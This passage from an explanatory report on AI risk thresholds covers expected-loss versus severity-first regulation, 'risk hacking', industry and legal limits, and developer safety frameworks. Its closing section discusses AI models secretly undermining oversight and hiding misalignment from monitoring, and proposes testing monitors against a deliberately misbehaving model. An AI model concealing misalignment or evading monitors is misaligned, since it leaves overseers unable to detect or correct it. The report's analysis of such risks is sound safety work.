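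The critics also worry that the agreement produced by narrow questions can hide a larger disagreement. If nine experts agree about every step but would disagree about the total, the source of their disagreement is how the steps fit together. The analyst has then settled that question alone, and the published range doesn't reflect the experts' different views on it.

SaferAI replies that its experts found narrow questions easier to reason about. It cites research from 1988 to 1996 in which people made better estimates when they divided up a problem, though it admits that this may not hold for AI risk. It also argues that some apparent disagreement about totals arises because experts are picturing different scenarios, such as an attack on a bank with good defences and an attack on a dentist's office. Narrow questions make it more likely that they are estimating the same thing.

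A single total would also hide where a safeguard would help most. If the model is divided into parts, a reader who thinks the total is too high can point to the number that seems wrong.

The critics are probably right about the total, at least while the models leave out how attackers and defenders react. SaferAI accepts that it doesn't know whether the gain from asking easier questions outweighs the errors from combining the answers. Nobody has yet compared direct and modelled estimates for the same cyber scenario. SaferAI hopes to ask experts for both kinds of estimate in future and use the direct ones to adjust its models. If a panel estimates $150 million and the model gives $400 million, the analyst can ask the experts what they considered that the model left out.

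## Comparing an estimate with a limit and checking whether it can be trusted

To decide whether a risk is acceptable, someone has to combine its estimated probability and severity, compare the result with a limit, and judge whether the estimate is reliable enough for the decision.

### Combining probability and severity

The definition of risk in the EU's AI Act doesn't specify how to combine probability and severity. Gasiola and colleagues discuss calculating expected loss, giving priority to severity, and weighing the risk against a system's benefits and the cost of regulating it.

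Ranking AI systems by expected loss can give the opposite order to ranking them by severity first. In an invented example, one system helps run a power grid and has a 1 in 1 million chance each year of causing a blackout that costs €10 billion. The other is a shopping assistant that overcharges a million customers by €1 each every year.

| | Grid system | Shopping assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm in a year | 1 in 1 million | practically certain |
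| Loss from one event | €10 billion | €1 |
| Expected loss in a year | €10,000 | €1 million |
| Exceeds a limit of €100,000 on expected loss? | No | Yes |
| Exceeds a limit of €1 million on the loss from one event? | Yes | No |

A regulator that uses expected loss would deal with the shopping assistant and leave the grid system alone. A regulator that puts severity first would examine the grid system instead, because it starts with how bad one event could be and estimates probabilities only for systems that could do severe harm.

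Assessing severity first makes sense when severity is easier to estimate than probability, as is often true of disasters that have never happened. If the true chance of a blackout were 1 in 1,000, the grid system's expected loss would be €10 million, and a regulator that trusted the original estimate would have missed this risk. But assessing severity first can overlook small harms that add up. With a billion customers, the shopping assistant would overcharge them by a total of €1 billion a year without attracting any scrutiny, unless the regulator counted a year of overcharging as one event.

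A regulator can also weigh the harm against the benefits. Suppose that the shopping assistant saves its customers €3 million a year, and that a compulsory price check would cost €200,000 and prevent 90% of the overcharging.

| Response | Benefit | Remaining harm | Cost of the rule | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | €3 million | €1 million | €0 | €2 million |
| Compulsory price check | €3 million | €100,000 | €200,000 | €2.7 million |
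| Ban | €0 | €0 | €0 | €0 |

The price check performs best, but it would reject a €200,000 safeguard for the grid system even if the safeguard removed 90% of the risk, because the expected loss would fall by only €9,000. Weighing expected loss against costs can therefore overlook rare disasters, just as using expected loss alone can. Gasiola and colleagues suggest combining it with severity first.

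Benefits can be even harder to estimate than harms. It is hard to predict, for example, how much a particular AI system will contribute to curing cancer. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo on a meeting of experts convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, accepts that benefits should count but recommends concentrating on harm until measurement improves.

### Whether the AI Act puts severity first

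Gasiola and colleagues argue that the AI Act implies a severity-first approach. The Act bans some uses of AI, imposes requirements on high-risk uses and leaves most others alone. With some exceptions, it bans the police from using AI to identify people in public places in real time from their faces or other physical features, however likely harm is. It lists uses as high-risk only if their potential effects are severe. Probability is considered afterwards, when a provider can take its own system out of the high-risk class if it judges that the system poses no significant risk.

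A system's purpose matters too. The Act bans AI that infers employees' emotions at work, but allows it for medical or safety reasons.

The police example is weaker evidence than it seems. A system that scans a crowd interferes with the privacy of everyone in it, so the probability of harm is close to 100% and the expected loss may also be high. Some other bans mention probability, including one on systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities in a way "reasonably likely" to cause significant harm. Gasiola and colleagues treat probability as a second step, after severity. The process for classifying high-risk systems better supports their reading. Still, the Act's definition of risk doesn't put severity or probability first, so a regulator could read the Act differently.

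### Choosing definitions that make a risk look small

The Act leaves much of the assessment to companies that sell or use AI, and they have less work to do if they find that the risk is low. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which a company picks whichever interpretation suits it. A company can do this without false data. For example, if the medical chatbot described earlier injures 100 people a year over a billion interactions, the company could report one injury per ten million interactions instead of 100 injuries a year.

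| What the company does | Reported figure |
|---|---|
| Counts every injury in a year | 100 |
| Subtracts the 70 injuries that a search engine would have caused | 30 |
| Counts only the third that need hospital treatment | 10 |
| Reports the low end of its uncertainty interval, half the best estimate | 5 |
| Divides by a billion interactions | 1 in 200 million |

A company could defend each of these choices, yet the first and last rows describe the same chatbot. Asking for estimates under several definitions would show how much the results depend on the definition. A regulator could also fix the definitions before anyone collects data, so that companies could not choose them after seeing the results.

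### Risk thresholds in aviation and nuclear power

A risk threshold is a level of risk above which a system should not go ahead without further safeguards. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) draws on industries that already have such limits. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should be no more than 1 in a billion per flight hour. At that rate, a fleet that flies 10 million hours a year would have one such failure every 100 years on average.

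A limit's unit of exposure matters as much as its number. If a chatbot has a billion conversations a day, a limit of one catastrophe per billion conversations would allow one every day.

Engineers cannot confirm the aviation figure through test flights alone, because by the rule of three that would take about 3 billion hours without a failure. They can instead combine the failure rates of a plane's parts, as in a fault tree. A language model has no comparable parts with known failure rates, so its developer could not use this method to show that it meets such a limit.

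The UK nuclear industry uses two limits for a member of the public's yearly risk of death from a plant's operation. A risk above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in 1 million is "broadly acceptable". Many industries that use two limits require operators to make any risk between them "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding a safeguard unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

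Suppose 10,000 people near a plant each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying because of it in a year. A safeguard that halved that chance would save 0.05 lives a year, worth €250,000 if the value of a statistical life is €5 million. If the safeguard cost €300,000 a year, it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the operator would probably still have to install it. If it cost €10 million a year, the operator could refuse. Critics object that the rule is vague because it doesn't specify where between these sums a cost becomes grossly disproportionate.

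### From a limit on risk to a limit on capability

AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. These are levels of ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, at which a company must add safeguards. In *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls them the most common type of threshold for biological risks. Regulators also use compute thresholds, which are based on the amount of calculation used to train a model. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as posing systemic risk. Koessler and colleagues would use compute only to pick out models that need a closer look.

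Capability is easier to test than risk, but risk can change while capability stays the same. If ten times as many criminals gain access to a model, the expected harm may rise tenfold. A limit on capability can also be needlessly strict if other obstacles would stop criminals from doing any harm.

Koessler and colleagues propose using a limit on risk to set the limit on capability. For example, if a regulator decides that an AI system may add at most $50 million a year to fraud losses, it could use a risk model that links those losses to the system's score on a benchmark to set the highest score allowed.

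| Benchmark score | Estimated extra loss in a year |
|---|---|
| 20% | $10 million |
| 40% | $35 million |
| 60% | $80 million |

If straight lines connect these points, the extra loss reaches $50 million at a score of about 47%. The company could require stronger safeguards at or above that score, without re-estimating the losses for every new model.

If the true loss might be twice the estimate, the company should act when the estimate reaches $25 million, which corresponds to a score of 32%. Caputo and colleagues recommend safety buffers of this kind, with larger buffers where measurements are less accurate and where the possible harm is more severe.

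Stating a limit on risk in a common unit, such as expected deaths, also lets a company be equally cautious about cyber attacks and biological weapons. If the company chooses the limit in advance, it cannot so easily decide later that whatever risk it finds is acceptable. But a limit gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate, and estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, and let risk estimates inform their decisions without determining them.

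### What the law requires

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce the remaining risk until it is "judged to be acceptable", but sets no numerical limit.

For the most capable general-purpose models, companies can follow the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Before releasing a model, a company that signs the code must identify the systemic risks, develop scenarios, estimate each risk and compare it with criteria for acceptable risk. If a risk is unacceptable, the company adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It must also forecast when its models will reach the next risk tier, and may give the forecast as a probability distribution.

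The tiers must be measurable, based on capabilities and fixed in advance, according to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. This makes it harder for a company to relax its standards just before a release. But each company chooses how much risk it accepts, so two companies could both follow the code but set very different limits. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set risk limits, and Caputo and colleagues would leave the question to governments and public debate.

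California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. It allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, but Stelling, Murray and colleagues note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) that it is unclear what counts as a violation. New York's RAISE Act also requires such frameworks, according to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* announcement.

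The Longterm Wiki summarises California's definition of catastrophic risk as foreseeable harm to 50 or more people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. This sets a size of harm but no probability, so a foreseeable disaster could have a yearly chance of 1 in 10 or 1 in 10 million. The definition also leaves out losses that build up over many incidents. If AI helped criminals steal $275,000 from each of 10,000 companies, the losses would total $2.75 billion, but no single theft would reach $1 billion.

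### What developers have committed to

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the frameworks of 12 AI developers against 65 criteria in December 2025. None of the developers stated how much risk it would accept in terms of both probability and severity. Three, OpenAI, xAI and Magic, put at least rough numbers on the size of harm, as California's SB 53 does. The table compares OpenAI's and xAI's numbers with those in SB 53.

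| | Size of harm | Probability limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | None |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage | None |
| SB 53 | Harm to 50 or more people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | None |

A limit on a smaller harm isn't necessarily stricter. A company that accepted a 10% yearly chance of 100 deaths would be accepting ten expected deaths a year, while one that accepted a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of 5,000 deaths would be accepting half of one.

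The median framework scored 18% overall, and Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%. These scores depend on SaferAI's judgement and on criteria from its own earlier work, and SaferAI helped to write the framework that came third. The scores also measure what companies have written, so a company could set a limit far too high and still score well. The finding about probabilities is more reliable, because anyone can check it by reading the 12 documents.

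A limit on added, or marginal, risk also needs a baseline. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) distinguishes limits that use a fixed historical standard from limits on marginal risk. Stelling and colleagues found clauses in the OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks that let each company consider its competitors' practices. If a rival's model already enabled $50 million of fraud a year, a similar model might add almost nothing to that total and so pass a marginal-risk test, even though it would enable just as much fraud on its own.

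Meta's earlier framework reserved its strictest response for models that could "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Its newer *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* considers whether a model would "substantially contribute" to one. The new wording could cover more models, but Meta doesn't define how large a contribution must be to count as substantial.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), one developer has a numerical threshold for biological and chemical risks. The threshold applies to the model's answers, so it doesn't limit the harm people may do with them. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) still found that leading companies' frameworks sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, and it advised Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk.

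Anthropic has begun to publish regular assessments of catastrophic risk, starting with its *Risk Report* of February 2026, but it gives its main conclusions in words rather than numbers. In a separate *Sabotage Risk Report*, it rated the risk of harmful actions by its model Claude Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". The February report rated the risk from AI automating research and development as very low. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this rating.

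### The dispute over false precision

People wary of numerical limits worry about false precision. An estimate of 0.3% a year can look like a measurement even if it is mostly opinion, so decision-makers may trust it too much.

SaferAI replies in *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* that companies already make such judgements without stating them. The paper describes a typical argument about whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. One person thinks the model is too dangerous because it could cause over a million deaths. The other puts the chance at about 5% and finds that acceptable, because holding back AI seems at least as risky. Until they name a number, they can't tell whether they disagree about the chance of harm or about how much risk to accept. A capability threshold with no stated risk behind it leaves out both the estimated chance of harm and the level of risk the company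 accepts.

A rating in words can also cover a wide range of probabilities. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of a document on its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, changing the stated risk of misalignment (AI acting against its developers' intentions) from "low" to "very low". In August, it raised the rating to "low". Readers cannot tell from these ratings how much the risk changed. If "very low" meant a yearly chance below 1 in 10,000 and "low" meant anything from there up to 1 in 100, the risk could have risen a hundredfold or hardly at all.

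The Oxford meeting reached a middle position. Caputo and colleagues recommend numerical estimates wherever modelling is possible. They consider cyber attacks a good candidate for this because organisations already report incidents and because small attacks using AI will probably come before large ones. Where the uncertainty is unacceptably large, as it may be for loss of control over AI, they recommend systematic qualitative modelling, in which analysts would describe a set of harmful scenarios in advance. A scenario that fully occurred would belong to the highest risk tier, and partial versions to lower tiers. Where even scenarios are unworkable, the tiers would depend on the AI system's capabilities.

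This division is sensible, although at least three of the memo's 15 authors are from SaferAI, so the memo isn't independent support for SaferAI's position. The division also leaves open how much uncertainty is too much, which depends on the limit. Suppose the limit is a 0.1% chance of disaster a year.

| 90% uncertainty interval | Comparison with the limit |
|---|---|
| 0.2% to 50% | Very probably above it |
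| 0.00001% to 0.05% | Very probably below it |
| 0.05% to 0.2% | Unclear |

The last interval is the most precise in relative terms, since its upper end is only four times its lower end, but it is the only one that doesn't help with the decision. A very rough estimate can be good enough if its whole range is on one side of the limit and the analyst has not made the range too narrow.

SaferAI also points to nuclear power, where early risk estimates were poor. Publishing them exposed the methods to criticism, and both the estimates and reactor safety improved. AI developers may find this harder to repeat, because a reactor can run for decades while a new AI model may replace the last one within months.

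### Checks for a reader

The table lists nine checks for any risk estimate and applies them to Anthropic's August 2026 rating of misalignment risk. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on LessWrong, explains how Anthropic reached that rating. For each of several kinds of misalignment, the company combined the chance that a model has the problem, the harm that would follow, and the chance that nobody would prevent that harm.

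| Check | What to look for | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A harm that later observers could recognise | Includes actions that only raise the risk of later harm, such as altering safety research |
| Exposure | The people, uses or years that the estimate covers | Two models: Mythos 5, and one for use only inside Anthropic |
| Unit | Deaths, money or another named quantity | Expected catastrophic harm, rated in words |
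| Baseline | The risk without the system | In effect zero, because the rating counts only harm by these models |
| Interval | A range with a stated probability | A single label, "low" |
| Shared causes | One assumption behind several numbers | Several ratings assume that the models cannot easily act in secret |
| Omitted scenarios | An allowance for routes to harm that nobody listed | A separate term for routes outside the eight on the list, also rated low |
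| Who chose the method | Someone with no stake in the result | Anthropic, which built the models |
| Refutation | An observation that would show the estimate to be wrong | Proof that a model had secretly undermined Anthropic's oversight |

The label "low" mixes the size of the risk with uncertainty about it. Anthropic said it raised the rating from "very low" because disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Anthropic's best estimate of the risk may have risen, or only the range around that estimate may have widened.

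The allowance for omitted routes is good practice, but the post finds the argument for rating it low unsatisfying because it amounts to saying that Anthropic tried to think of other routes and found none that mattered. Safeguards can also fail in ways analysts don't expect. The same report disclosed that Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with its bioweapon filters off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. That concerns a different risk, but any estimate of it that assumed the filters were always on would have been too low.

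The shared assumption matters most. Anthropic treats the lack of evidence of serious misalignment as a sign that there is none, which is reasonable only if its monitoring would probably have found any that existed. Suppose that, before anyone looked, there was a 10% chance that a model was seriously misaligned. If monitoring would detect such misalignment 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to 1.1%. If the model can hide it well enough that monitoring would detect it only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to 8.2%.

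Anthropic could test this assumption without waiting for a catastrophe. It could train a model to misbehave secretly, publish a forecast of how many of the model's harmful actions the monitoring team would catch out of 100, and then have the model attempt them. If Anthropic forecast 90 and the team caught 20, the assumption would be wrong, and so would every rating that depends on it.
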